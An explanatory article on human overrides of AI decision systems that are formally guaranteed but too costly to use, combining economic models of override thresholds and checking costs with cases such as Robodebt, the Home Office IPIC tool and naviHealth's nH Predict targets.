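# Human override of AI systems that is formally guaranteed but too costly to use

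## What is a human override, and how can one exist but be unusable?

In a human override, a person rejects, changes or stops what an AI system has decided, recommended or begun. Organisations that let AI systems make or shape decisions about benefits, loans, medical scans or job applications usually give somebody the right to do this, and record it in policies and job descriptions. The right can stay in force even though nobody uses it, because using it takes too much time, money or skill, or puts the person's career at too much risk.

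A hypothetical insurer uses an AI model to propose decisions on 10,000 claims a day. Twenty reviewers, each working eight hours a day, may reject any proposal, but they have less than a minute per claim if they review them all. Managers may switch the model off at any time, but the 210 assessors who decided claims by hand before the model arrived have all left.

A reviewer here is a person whose job is to check an AI system's outputs and who has the right to override them. The insurer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The company that built the model is the developer, or "provider" in EU law. The insurer can reject a proposal or stop using the model, but may well have to ask the developer to retrain it.

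The reviewers' right is a case-level override, which rejects or changes one output, such as one denial. It protects one claimant, but the model may repeat the mistake on the next file. The managers' right is a system-level stop, which suspends, rolls back or withdraws the whole system. This ends all the model's errors at once, but also all its correct decisions. Claims keep arriving, so the insurer then needs the staff, skills, tools and procedures to process them without the model. Its assessors provided this manual fallback.

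*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes two levels of override in a hospital. A radiologist who finds that the AI has misread a scan changes the report for that patient. A clinical lead who sees a pattern of wrong readings suspends the tool for the affected conditions and reports the problem to the vendor.

Frontline staff can hold both the right to reject individual decisions and the right to pause the whole system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how the EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes a formal way for operators to pause an entire system, without risk of reprisal, when they suspect a systemic fault. At the invented insurer, only managers can pause the system, so a reviewer who sees twenty identical wrong denials in one morning can only reject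 them and report the problem by email.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Policies often describe such arrangements as "human in the loop", "human on the loop" or "human in command". The European Commission, presenting its expert group's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, names all three as ways to secure proper oversight. A human in the loop must approve each action before it takes effect. A human on the loop monitors a system that acts by itself, and can step in. A human in command, or "over the loop", controls whether and how the organisation uses the system.

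A human in the loop and a human on the loop differ in what happens when the person does nothing. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) call the human in the loop a gate, because the process yields no decision without that person's contribution. They call the human on the loop a switch, because the decision goes out by default but the person can divert it. They place the change between two neighbouring steps on an established scale of automation. On the first step, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves; on the next, the person has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. The scale treats this as one more increase in machine authority, but Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind.

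The insurer could hold every proposal until a reviewer clicks "approve", or release every proposal at six o'clock unless a reviewer has rejected it. A claim that nobody has read waits in the queue under the approval rule but goes through under the veto rule. However, a reviewer with a quota can empty the queue by approving everything, and then the two rules give the same result.

For this reason Baum and Laux do not count a person who approves every output without real judgement as an overseer. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, call this a veneer of human oversight on an essentially automated process. The person's approval is a formality, and the system was not designed to use their judgement.

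One person can occupy several of these positions at once. In Baum and Laux's example of a self-driving car, the driver must confirm each lane change, and so is in the loop for lane changes. The car picks the route unless the driver overrules it, so the driver is only on the loop for that decision. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, though a person may be able to set its sensitivity beforehand. A company's assurance that it keeps a human in the loop therefore means little unless it specifies which decisions the assurance covers.

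### Formal and real authority

Economists who study organisations distinguish formal authority from real authority. Formal authority is the right to decide, as recorded in rules, contracts and job descriptions. Real authority is effective control over what is decided. A reviewer at the insurer has formal authority over every claim in her queue. If she can study only a few dozen of them properly in a day, she has real authority over only those, and the rest are decided as the model proposes.

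Manheim and Homewood define control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", a definition they take from research on company boards. A job description can give someone the right to terminate something without giving them the capacity to do it.

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a profiling algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, each with a different level of support, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). Client advisers had the authority to override a classification, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. The system also presented its results in a way that made it hard to judge whether a category suited the person. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared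 scrutiny from higher up. The EDPS concludes that the advisers, despite their formal role, could not in practice intervene meaningfully.

An override can go unused even when no manager forbids it. The EDPS notes that operators may not override an output because they fear the consequences, particularly if the system later turns out to have been right. The organisation may still hold them responsible for the outputs they let through. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do so.

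### What a usable override needs

For an override to be usable, the person who holds the right needs six things:

- Information about what the system decided, on what grounds, and whether anything has gone wrong. Gaube and colleagues break this down further: the relevant cues have to be available, the person has to notice them, and the person has to interpret them correctly. A denial that reaches the reviewer as a claim number and a red label fails at the start.
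- Time to use that information. The amount varies with the judgement. The EDPS contrasts checking that a picture shows a person driving, which is quick, with deciding whether the picture shows an offence.
- Competence, both to judge the case and to carry out the intervention. The EDPS partly blames inadequate training, along with limited transparency, for the trouble that Boeing 737 MAX pilots had in overriding the aircraft's automatic stabiliser control before the crashes of 2018 and 2019.
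- Permission, in the rules and from the people who enforce them. The EDPS checklist asks deployers to state the possibility of overriding explicitly in the operator's task description.
- A working means of intervening, which the person can reach and which changes the outcome. A factory robot may need a stop button. For a tool that assesses university applications, it may be enough that somebody can disregard the recommendation and report the problem to the provider.
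- A tolerable cost. Override cost is everything a person or organisation gives up by overriding: time, money, output, reputation, legal exposure or standing at work.

These conditions overlap. Reviewers often lack time or skill because the deployer earlier chose not to pay for more reviewers or to keep experienced staff.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) draw the contrast between a robot's stop button and an admissions tool in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and from that they derive a shorter list of conditions. An overseer needs causal power (some available action would avert the harm), epistemic access (they know of the risk and of that action), self-control (they can choose the action and carry it through) and fitting intentions (they want to avert the harm). Cost is not a separate condition.

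Australia's Robodebt scheme suggests that whether an override is usable depends partly on what staff give up by using it. From 2016 to 2019, this automated system compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under internal policies and targets that put volume ahead of accuracy. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) treats this as a failure of fitting intentions. But even an employee who wanted to protect claimants would presumably have missed targets by reviewing notices carefully, and ethics training would not have changed those targets.

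Gaube and colleagues build on the work of Sterz and colleagues and do make room for cost. Their framework came out of a 2025 research seminar that brought together computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers, and it gives two preconditions for a successful intervention:

- Oversight capability asks whether the overseer is able to act. It covers authority, skills, willingness, a correct understanding of the situation, and coordination where several people share the task.
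- Intervention feasibility asks whether the action is available and viable in the circumstances. It covers how often the work calls for intervention, the effort each one takes, its economic and reputational cost, its urgency, the harm that a wrong intervention or none at all could do, and the policies that govern it.

The insurer's managers are capable of overriding the model. They have the authority to switch it off and may fully understand why they should. But switching it off isn't feasible, because nobody is left to decide the claims. A reviewer can face the same problem on a smaller scale. She knows that a denial is wrong and has the right to reject it, but she will fall behind her quota if she stops to write down her reasons.

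Gaube and colleagues' framework explains economic and reputational cost in terms of the economic implications of intervening and of delay, but it doesn't specify who bears them. This matters a good deal at the insurer, because overriding the system takes the reviewer's time and harms her standing, while the benefit goes to a claimant she will never meet. The two preconditions, capability and feasibility, also overlap. The framework places willingness under capability and cost under feasibility, but a reviewer who expects trouble for overriding will soon be less willing to do it.

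The framework also doesn't set a point at which the burden of using an override becomes too high. Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. This revealed gaps in oversight. In the hiring case, for example, two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. Gaube and colleagues did not measure whether overrides became easier to use.

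### Cases that resemble an unusable override

In some organisations, the people described as overseers have no right to override. In 2020 the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school-leaving and other exam grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an External Advisory Group, but according to the EDPS the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Making overrides easier would have made no difference to the group, because it had none to use. The Polish job centres whose managers prohibited overrides are close to this case, because advisers there had the right only formally.

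An override can also fail for technical reasons, which is a separate problem. Sterz and colleagues give a malfunctioning stop button as an example of a "pseudo-option", an action that only seems to influence the system. Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes software that prevents a human decision from taking effect, as when a doctor corrects a diagnostic tool's conclusion and the algorithm overrules her. Engineers can look for such faults by testing the button, but an unusable override would pass that test. The insurer's switch may turn the model off every time somebody tries it on a quiet Sunday, even if it would be too costly for a manager to use on a working day.

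An override may also go unused because the system is seldom wrong. The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change, is then low for a good reason. In the EDPS's view, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly is poorly designed, and deployers should keep it out of production until they have dealt with the risks. Baum and Laux argue that an unused override can still be worth having, because a watchful person who lets a sound output through has no effect on that output but would have stopped a defective one. Much of effective oversight consists of this kind of watching.

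Suppose the insurer's reviewers correctly reject ten proposals a day. If the model makes ten errors a day, the reviewers catch every error. If it makes 500, then 490 wrong decisions reach claimants. The override rate is 0.1% in both cases, so telling them apart requires counting the errors that reviewers let through.

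## At what point does an override cost too much to use?

An override costs too much to use when the person with the right to override would lose more by using it than by letting a wrong output through. This depends on how much she knows about the case, what she would lose by overriding, and how much of the harm from a wrong output falls on her. Economists explained why knowledge matters long before insurers used AI to decide claims.

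### When the better-informed side decides

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, describe a boss and a subordinate who have to choose a project. At first all the projects look alike to both, and some are so bad that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. Each can spend effort to find out what the projects are worth, and learns either everything or nothing. More effort improves the chance of learning everything. The subordinate then recommends a project, and the boss, who has formal authority, may overrule him.

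If the boss knows what the projects are worth, she picks the one that suits her best. If she has learned nothing about them, she approves her subordinate's recommendation. She knows he may have chosen the project for his own benefit, but on average it still does her some good, and a project she picked blindly could be a disaster. The subordinate then has real authority, although she keeps the formal right to decide. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping. In their theory, an uninformed boss does it because she has no better option, not because she is negligent.

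The boss's effort to investigate depends on what she stands to gain, which is little if her subordinate is competent and has similar interests. Let B be her profit from the project she likes best, e the chance that the subordinate is informed, and α the share of B that she can expect from the project he likes best. By becoming informed, she gains (1 − αe)B. This is 75% of B if e and α are both 50%, but less than 10% of B if both are 95%.

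At the insurer, the reviewer corresponds to the boss and the AI to the subordinate. She may reject any proposal, but she has no better decision to replace it with until she has read the file. Aghion and Tirole also find that a boss loses real authority when she supervises too many subordinates or when delay is harmful. If she trusts the subordinate enough and the decision is urgent enough, she approves the proposal without reviewing it.

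They argue that some overload is even good for a firm, because subordinates show more initiative when their boss has less time to overrule them. The insurer doesn't get this benefit, because its AI analyses claims equally thoroughly however often reviewers reject its proposals. Overloading the reviewers therefore saves wages but brings no extra initiative.

Aghion and Tirole also consider a boss who lets the subordinate start a project without approval and can stop it later at a high cost. She then lets the project run even if she knows of a better one, unless the alternative is much better for her. They give the impeachment of a president as an example. An organisation may choose this arrangement as a compromise between approving every decision in advance and giving up control. A human on the loop is in a similar position.

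Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the theory to commercial AI systems that advise managers. He argues that a system can acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs between them, even if managers still sign off on each decision. His experiments measure how far such systems change their recommendations when circumstances change, but not how often managers depart from the advice.

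### Giving the final say to a person or to an AI

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt the theory to an organisation that has both a human employee and an AI, and must give one of them the final say. The AI takes over the investigating that the boss did in the original theory. They make these assumptions:

- The AI learns what every option is worth in a known share of cases, at no extra cost per case. This share is its reliability.
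- When the AI has learned this, it picks the option that is best for the organisation.
- The employee has to spend effort to learn the same thing, and partly has interests of their own. A lorry driver may want to pass through a friend's town at lunchtime.
- Whichever of the two lacks the final say can report what they have learned, and the other can verify it.

The employee works harder when they have the final say, because the AI can't overrule what they find. Suppose the AI is 90% reliable, and the employee gets half as much from the organisation's preferred option as from their own. With the simplest effort cost Athey and colleagues use, the employee learns what the options are worth in 55% of cases if they have the final say, and in 10% if the AI has it. Under both arrangements, the employee makes less effort as the AI becomes more reliable.

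This can make a more reliable AI worse for the organisation. In the same worked example, suppose the employee's favourite option is worth 80% as much to the organisation as the organisation's own favourite. An AI with a reliability below 75% then leaves the organisation worse off than no AI would, because the employee's lost effort outweighs what the AI contributes. Above 80%, the organisation should always give the AI the final say. Athey and colleagues conclude that some organisations would do best to deliberately limit the AI's reliability, or even to use a biased AI whose choices the employee dislikes enough to put in effort to avoid them. The paper does not test these theoretical results on real employees.

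This theory assumes that an employee with the final say can reject the AI's choice at no cost. If an override is so costly that the employee would never use it, their effort influences the decision no more than it would if the AI had the final say, so they would presumably stop making the effort. An organisation could therefore give reviewers formal authority in order to keep them attentive, but lose their attention by making overrides too costly.

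### A threshold for a single decision

A simple model shows where the point lies. It is illustrative, and its numbers are invented.

A reviewer thinks that an output is wrong with probability p. She suffers a loss L if she accepts a wrong output, and a loss G if she rejects a right one. Overriding costs her c, whether or not she turns out to be right. On average, accepting the output costs her pL, and overriding it costs her c + (1 − p)G. Overriding pays only if

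p > (c + G) / (L + G)

Let L be 100 and G be 20. If an override costs 5, she should override once she is more than 21% sure that the output is wrong. If it costs 50, she needs to be more than 58% sure. At a cost of 100 the threshold reaches 100%, and from there on she does at least as well by accepting the output, even if she has proof that it is wrong.

A high threshold for overriding is sometimes justified. If rejecting a correct output does as much harm as accepting a wrong one, a reviewer should override only when she is more than 50% sure the output is wrong, even if overriding takes no effort and carries no penalty.

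McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, analyse a similar threshold. In their model the decision-maker faces an extra penalty only if she departs from the recommendation and turns out to be wrong. A judge, for example, may fear the consequences if she releases a defendant the algorithm recommended jailing and he then commits a crime. Suppose the harm from jailing someone needlessly is 1 and the harm from releasing someone who reoffends is 4. The judge should release anyone whose risk of reoffending is 20% or less. If she expects a further personal penalty of 5 for a bad release against the recommendation, her limit drops to 10%. When the algorithm recommends jail, she therefore jails people whose risk she estimates at between 10% and 20%, whom she would have released at the same estimate if there had been no recommendation.

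McLaughlin and Spiess show that such penalties waste information that only the decision-maker has. A penalty raises the reviewer's threshold by increasing G. With c at 5, an extra penalty of 100 for a wrong override raises her threshold from 21% to 57%, about as much as raising c to 50 would. However, a penalty for being wrong never deters a reviewer who is certain, since she doesn't expect to incur it. Paperwork, delay and a missed quota burden her just as much when she is right, so they can stop her from overriding even when she is certain. The next section covers real cases of both kinds of deterrent.

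### When other people bear the loss

At an insurer, most of the harm from a wrong denial falls on the claimant, whereas the example so far has put all of it on the reviewer. Suppose the claimant bears 70 of the 100 and the reviewer bears 30, since she may have to deal with a complaint. She still bears all of G and c. At an override cost of 5, her threshold for overriding is 50%, compared with 21% when everyone's losses are counted. When she is between 21% and 50% sure that a denial is wrong, letting it through is therefore better for her but worse overall. At an override cost of 30 or more, she never overrides.

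The cost of overriding is also divided unevenly. The private override cost is what the person who overrides gives up, and the social override cost is what everyone gives up in total. A reviewer who loses a €200 bonus for overriding too often bears a private cost, but the bonus is not a social cost because the insurer keeps the money. If an override delays other people's claims, the delay is a social cost that she may not feel. Fifteen minutes of her working time cost the insurer wages, but she loses something only if she has a quota to meet or other work to finish.

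The social cost is a good reason to override less often, because somebody loses the time or money. But if her private cost is higher than the social cost, she will accept outputs she should reject. If an override costs society 5 but costs her 50, her threshold for overriding is 58% instead of 21%, even if she cares about the claimant as much as about herself.

Reviewers can also override too often for the same reason. If the insurer blames a reviewer heavily for every wrong output she accepts, while somebody else bears the loss from rejecting a right one, L is 100 for her but G is zero. At an override cost of 5, she rejects any output she thinks has more than a 5% chance of being wrong.

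*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) examines this conflict for workers who can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI and check the result, or hand it over without checking. In its illustrative settings, the AI succeeds in 65% of tasks and the worker in 75%. A worker who can't spot the AI's errors, and for whom doing the task by hand takes 3 units of effort, gains 1.5 units by doing it herself and 3.1 by handing it over. Although she understands the AI perfectly well, she chooses to hand the task over, which gives her institution 4.9 units instead of the 6.6 it would gain if she did the task herself.

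Huang and colleagues also find that workers switch abruptly between these options. A small difference in how well a worker spots errors, or in how good the AI is, can move the worker from checking carefully to not checking at all. An insurer that raises its reviewers' quota slightly might therefore see no effect for months and then lose most of its checks at once.

Legal liability could shift some of the claimant's loss back to the insurer. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, 2026) conclude from a theoretical model that holding operators of AI systems liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the systems. An insurer that compensates claimants for wrong denials but doesn't change its reviewers' quotas would not meet this condition.

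### The cost of looking

The threshold matters only once a reviewer has some idea of whether an output is wrong, and finding out takes effort. Suppose that a share q of all outputs is wrong and that a check, which costs k, always reveals the error. A reviewer who accepts everything unchecked loses qL per claim on average. If she checks every claim, she pays k each time, and she also pays c whenever she finds an error. Checking pays only if

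q(L − c) > k

Let L be 100 again, c be 5 and k be 2. Checking is then worthwhile when more than 2.1% of outputs are wrong. If the insurer's AI is wrong on 5% of claims, the reviewers check everything and correct every error, at an average cost of 2.25 per claim. The developer then improves the AI until only 1% of its outputs are wrong. A check still costs 2 but now saves only 0.95 on average, so the reviewers stop checking. The average cost per claim falls to 1. However, 100 wrong decisions a day now reach claimants, up from none, and each is as serious as before.

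If L counts everybody's losses, the reviewers are right to stop checking. If they bear only 30 of the 100, checking is worthwhile for them only when more than 8% of outputs are wrong. In that case, they would not have checked the older, worse AI either.

The override cost also affects whether reviewers check for errors, because they have no reason to look for an error that would be too costly to override. If c rises from 5 to 80, checking is worthwhile only above an error share of 10%, even though the check itself costs no more than before.

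The effort needed to check an AI's output depends on the work. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which deals with AI in regulated firms, contrasts extracting data from documents with work that depends on judgement. Checking an extracted figure takes much less effort than producing it, so a tool can be worthwhile even if people review everything. In judgement-heavy work, checking a decision takes nearly as much effort as making it, so full review uses up what the tool saves.

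Real checks also miss errors. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a reviewer who is more likely to find an error the longer she looks. In his example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it adds ten hours of work later. Checking then saves time on average if the AI is wrong more than about 0.85% of the time. Above that rate, a reviewer who knows how reliable the AI is spends less time checking a better AI, so she still lets errors through at a rate of 0.85%.

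Her estimate of the AI's reliability matters a lot in this model. If she thinks the AI errs a tenth as often as it does, she can save about 12 minutes per task but cause an average net loss of 33.5 minutes once somebody has dealt with the extra errors. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that was given nine figures to check in each of a series of briefs. When it was told that errors were a tenth as common as they were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. When it knew the true rate, it let none through. The experiment involved no human reviewers, and the AI reviewer had explicit instructions about costs, which people seldom get.

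An employer could try to restore checking by paying reviewers for accurate work. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that this becomes more expensive as the AI improves. When errors are rare, a reviewer who approves everything scores almost as well as one who checks carefully, so the employer has to offer a very large reward for a slightly better score. Under a simple payment per correct output, the minimum payment rises in proportion to 1/q, where q is the AI's error rate. If the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, the minimum payment is 100 times larger. More elaborate payments based on accuracy can slow the increase, but the payment still grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. Yin and colleagues avoid the problem by planting known errors and paying reviewers to catch them.

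Their work builds on research by Wharton business school professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Bastani and Cachon find that a rational manager may delay adopting a better AI, use it without oversight and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable one that keeps people engaged. Athey and colleagues had already reached the last conclusion in a different way.

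### The insurer's working day

Even reviewers who bear the full loss and want to check everything have limited time. The insurer's 20 reviewers work a combined 160 hours a day, which is 57.6 seconds for each of the 10,000 claims. Suppose an override takes 15 minutes because the reviewer has to write down her reasons and decide the claim herself. Each override then uses up the time meant for about 16 claims.

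| Share of claims overridden | Hours spent on overrides | Seconds left for each remaining claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 57.6 |
| 1% | 25 | 49 |
| 3% | 75 | 32 |
| 5% | 125 | 13 |
| 6.4% | 160 | 0 |

The reviewers can override at most 640 claims a day, and only if they spend no time on the other 9,360. If the AI got 8% of claims wrong, 160 wrong decisions would still go through even if the reviewers had a perfect list of the errors. If they override 5% of claims, they have about 13 seconds for each remaining claim, which is barely enough to open the file. Each override leaves a reviewer less time to find the next error, so overriding gets harder as the day goes on.

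Reviewers probably also need more than 57.6 seconds to check a claim properly. If the 210 assessors who used to decide claims by hand handled the same number in the same hours, they had about ten minutes for each. Suppose a proper check also takes ten minutes and 5% of the AI's proposals are wrong. The reviewers can then check and, where necessary, override about 890 claims a day. If they pick these at random, they catch about 45 of the 500 errors. They would catch only one or two more if an override took half as long, but about 83 in total if a check took half as long. To check every claim properly, the insurer would need 224 reviewers, more than the 210 assessors it used to employ.

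*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that even motivated supervisors can review only so much. A better AI may not help if it also adds to their work. In the paper's example, developers who use AI send a review agency three times as many applications, while improved screening halves the agency's error rate per application. The agency then approves 50% more harmful applications than before.

### What the model leaves out

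The model leaves out duty and professional pride. A reviewer who cares about the claimant's 70 as much as her own 30 acts as if she bore the full loss, and some reviewers would refuse to weigh a wrongful denial against their bonus at all. Such reviewers can override when the formula predicts that they won't, though they still have only 57.6 seconds. The Wharton article says that professional norms alone aren't enough to sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but it cites no measurements.

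The formulas also leave out learning. They value a check only by what it saves on the claim at hand, but a check may also maintain the reviewer's skills or expose a fault that affects thousands of other claims. Both would justify checking more often than the formulas suggest. *The Institutional Window* (2026) argues that a more reliable AI gives people fewer failures to learn from, so an employer has to deliberately create more practice. It calculates that for doctors to stay able to read scans unaided, a radiology department must have them read more than nine in ten cases without decisive input from the AI. This figure comes from a mathematical model and would be lower if doctors also learn by checking correct outputs.

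The model also takes the reviewer's estimate of p as given. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, allow for people who combine their own information with the AI's advice imperfectly. If an output has a 40% chance of being wrong and the reviewer puts it at 10%, she accepts it even at an override cost of 5. Lowering that cost would not help her, since her threshold is 17% even at a cost of zero. A later section covers experiments on whether people notice AI errors, which bear on how common such underestimates are.

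## What does it cost a reviewer to disagree with the system?

A reviewer who overrides an AI system may have to write an explanation, miss a performance target or fall behind on her other cases. She faces these burdens even when she is right, though she is usually blamed only if she turns out to be wrong. Most of what outsiders know about these burdens comes from leaked documents, former employees, campaigners and lawsuits, and the organisations involved dispute much of it.

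### Paperwork

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which applies fixed rules to migrants' records and recommends which action officials should consider next. A caseworker then accepts or rejects the recommendation. The campaign group Privacy International obtained some of the tool's training materials after a year of freedom of information requests. According to the group's *Automating the hostile environment*, caseworkers have to explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

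A caseworker who has to explain each rejection needs stronger doubts to reject a recommendation, so she will now accept those she only mildly doubts. The more effort the explanation takes, the more recommendations she will accept despite her doubts. Choosing a reason from a menu takes a few seconds, while writing an argument that a manager may read takes much longer. Privacy International doesn't say in its article which of these the tool requires or how often caseworkers reject recommendations.

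Privacy International believes that the longer period for changing a rejection also pushes officials towards acceptance, but this is less clear. Officials can still change a rejection after an acceptance would have become final, which favours acceptance in the end. But a caseworker who knows she can undo a rejection may also be more willing to reject in the first place.

The *Decision notice* (2024) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection and freedom of information regulator, records the Home Office's position in a dispute over information it had withheld. The Home Office says it has no targets for how many recommendations staff accept or reject, and encourages them to reject any action they consider inappropriate. It adds that accepting a recommendation doesn't carry out the action, because staff still have to enter it in the main casework systems. Accepting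 therefore takes some work too, although it needs no justification.

The Commissioner read the withheld passages and accepted this account. However, he was deciding whether the Home Office could keep those passages secret, not whether caseworkers review recommendations properly. Even without accept and reject targets, caseworkers may have to complete a certain number of cases. Privacy International mentions "punishing targets and casework backlogs" but gives no details. If caseworkers do have such targets, one who stops to write an explanation has less time for her other cases, even though nobody is counting her rejections.

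The two sides also disagree about how much a recommendation matters. The Home Office maintains that IPIC only helps decide which case a caseworker handles next, and the Commissioner agreed. Privacy International points to training materials that mention deportations, bail conditions and applications from EU citizens to stay in the UK. Accepting a bad recommendation does less harm if it only moves a case up the queue than if it influences the decision.

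On 18 August 2025, Privacy International filed a complaint with the ICO about IPIC and a second tool that helps officials review whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. Privacy International describes the explanation rule and the longer period for changing rejections as "design nudges" that discourage proper scrutiny. It also argues that human review is so weak in places that the tools may be making some decisions alone. With the tagging tool, for example, officials can only accept or reject a recommendation, while an automated "harm score" sets the minimum time a person wears the tag.

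Privacy International wants the ICO to order the Home Office to stop processing data through both tools, or at least to comply with data protection law. Its case page, *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, still recorded no decision in May 2026.

An explanation can also be worth the effort, because it may stop a caseworker from rejecting a sound recommendation out of habit and can help the Home Office find faulty rules. These reasons apply to acceptances as well, and a later section considers whether organisations should require the same explanation for acceptances and rejections.

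### Performance targets

At naviHealth, a subsidiary of the US insurer UnitedHealth Group, disagreeing with a forecast from the nH Predict tool could worsen an employee's performance figures. The company manages care after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage plans, private plans that provide publicly funded health insurance, mainly to people over 65. nH Predict compares each patient with a database of six million earlier patients and estimates, among other things, how many days the patient will need in a nursing home. UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020 and renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

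Care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed health workers, follow each patient's stay. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a coordinator may approve more days of care but may not deny them. If she can't tell whether the care is medically necessary, she refers the case to a medical director, a physician who makes the decision. She can therefore override the forecast in effect by approving days beyond it, and formally she doesn't need a physician's consent.

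Most of the public evidence about how this worked comes from Ross and Herman (2023), in *Finalist*, the Pulitzer Prize website's collection of their articles for the health news outlet STAT. They obtained internal documents with performance goals for coordinators, whom they call case managers. In 2022, naviHealth expected each coordinator to keep patients' stays within 3% of the days nH Predict had forecast. In 2023, it lowered the limit to less than 1%. A presentation to a larger group of staff tracked their monthly results against the new target. They met it early in the year but missed it in the summer.

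NaviHealth calculated the 1% allowance for days beyond nH Predict's forecast across all of a coordinator's patients together. One coordinator had 27 patients in 2023. If the tool had forecast 17 days for each of them, the total would have been 459 days and the allowance less than five, so keeping one patient for an extra week would have exceeded it.

The coordinator could still meet the target if other patients left early. NaviHealth counted short stays towards the 2023 figure, including those of patients who soon went back to hospital. A patient readmitted after five of their 17 days would free 12 days for others. The 2022 document didn't mention short stays. If naviHealth had previously left them out, the target may have tightened less than the two percentages suggest.

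The consequences of missing the target are less certain. Former employees told Ross and Herman that they risked discipline and even dismissal, whether or not Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Of the three employees interviewed about the target, only Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, agreed to be named. She said that naviHealth dismissed her in 2023 for failing to meet performance goals, including the one for length of stay. But she had also missed deadlines for filing documents, which she blamed on her daily patient load, and the company had first put her on a performance plan. From her account, the target seems to have contributed to her dismissal, but she might have been dismissed even if she had met it.

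Earlier internal messages suggest that coordinators also had reason to doubt that physicians would heed them. In 2021, coordinators complained that physicians were cutting off patients they had clearly marked as not ready to leave, including some who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager later told STAT that the company was unaware of these complaints and that it trains physicians to read the whole file. Lynch and other former case managers also said physicians refused most of their requests for longer stays. This is a further deterrent, because a coordinator who expects a refusal will damage her figures and use up time by asking, with little chance of helping the patient.

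NaviHealth also questioned staff about patients' appeals. Lynch said her supervisor told her she had too many and wanted to know why patients were appealing. A company spokesperson said NaviHealth asks about appeals to resolve the underlying problems and improve its service.

UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to refuse care or rewards employees for doing so. It calls the tool a guide that helps families and care providers plan. It says that medical directors make all decisions to deny care and apply Medicare's criteria to each patient. NaviHealth's spokesperson didn't dispute that the 1% target existed, but described it as one of several performance measures, based on company-wide data. The spokesperson said that if an employee missed it, supervisors would look more closely at the reasons and would not judge the employee on that figure alone.

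UnitedHealth's answer about medical directors could be entirely true, and coordinators could still face consequences for disagreeing with the forecast. The target applied to coordinators, who could approve a longer stay without involving a physician. It gave them a reason to refer a doubtful case instead of approving it, even if the physician who then decided had never seen the forecast. Closer scrutiny from a supervisor can also discourage disagreement, although much less than the threat of dismissal.

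In other cases, naviHealth took away the coordinators' authority altogether, so they could not override the system even if they were willing to accept the consequences. Until November 2023, internal rules prevented front-line staff from approving skilled nursing care in advance for most people who already lived in nursing homes. Staff had to send those requests to a physician, and a current employee said they were usually denied. NaviHealth disputed this and said the cases were complex enough to need a physician. It then lifted the restrictions after what it called an internal review.

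Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023 in the case *Lokken*. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) repeats the 1% target and alleges that the company disciplines and fires employees who deviate from the tool's predictions. It cites STAT for both points, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

The complaint also alleges that the tool has a 90% error rate and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. The 90% is the share of challenged denials that the insurer or a judge reversed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the figure is weak evidence about the denials that nobody challenged. The 0.2% comes from a study of a different kind of insurance, Affordable Care Act marketplace plans. For Medicare Advantage plans in general, patients appealed about 12% of refusals to authorise care in advance in 2023, according to the newsletter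 HEALTH CARE un-covered in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*.

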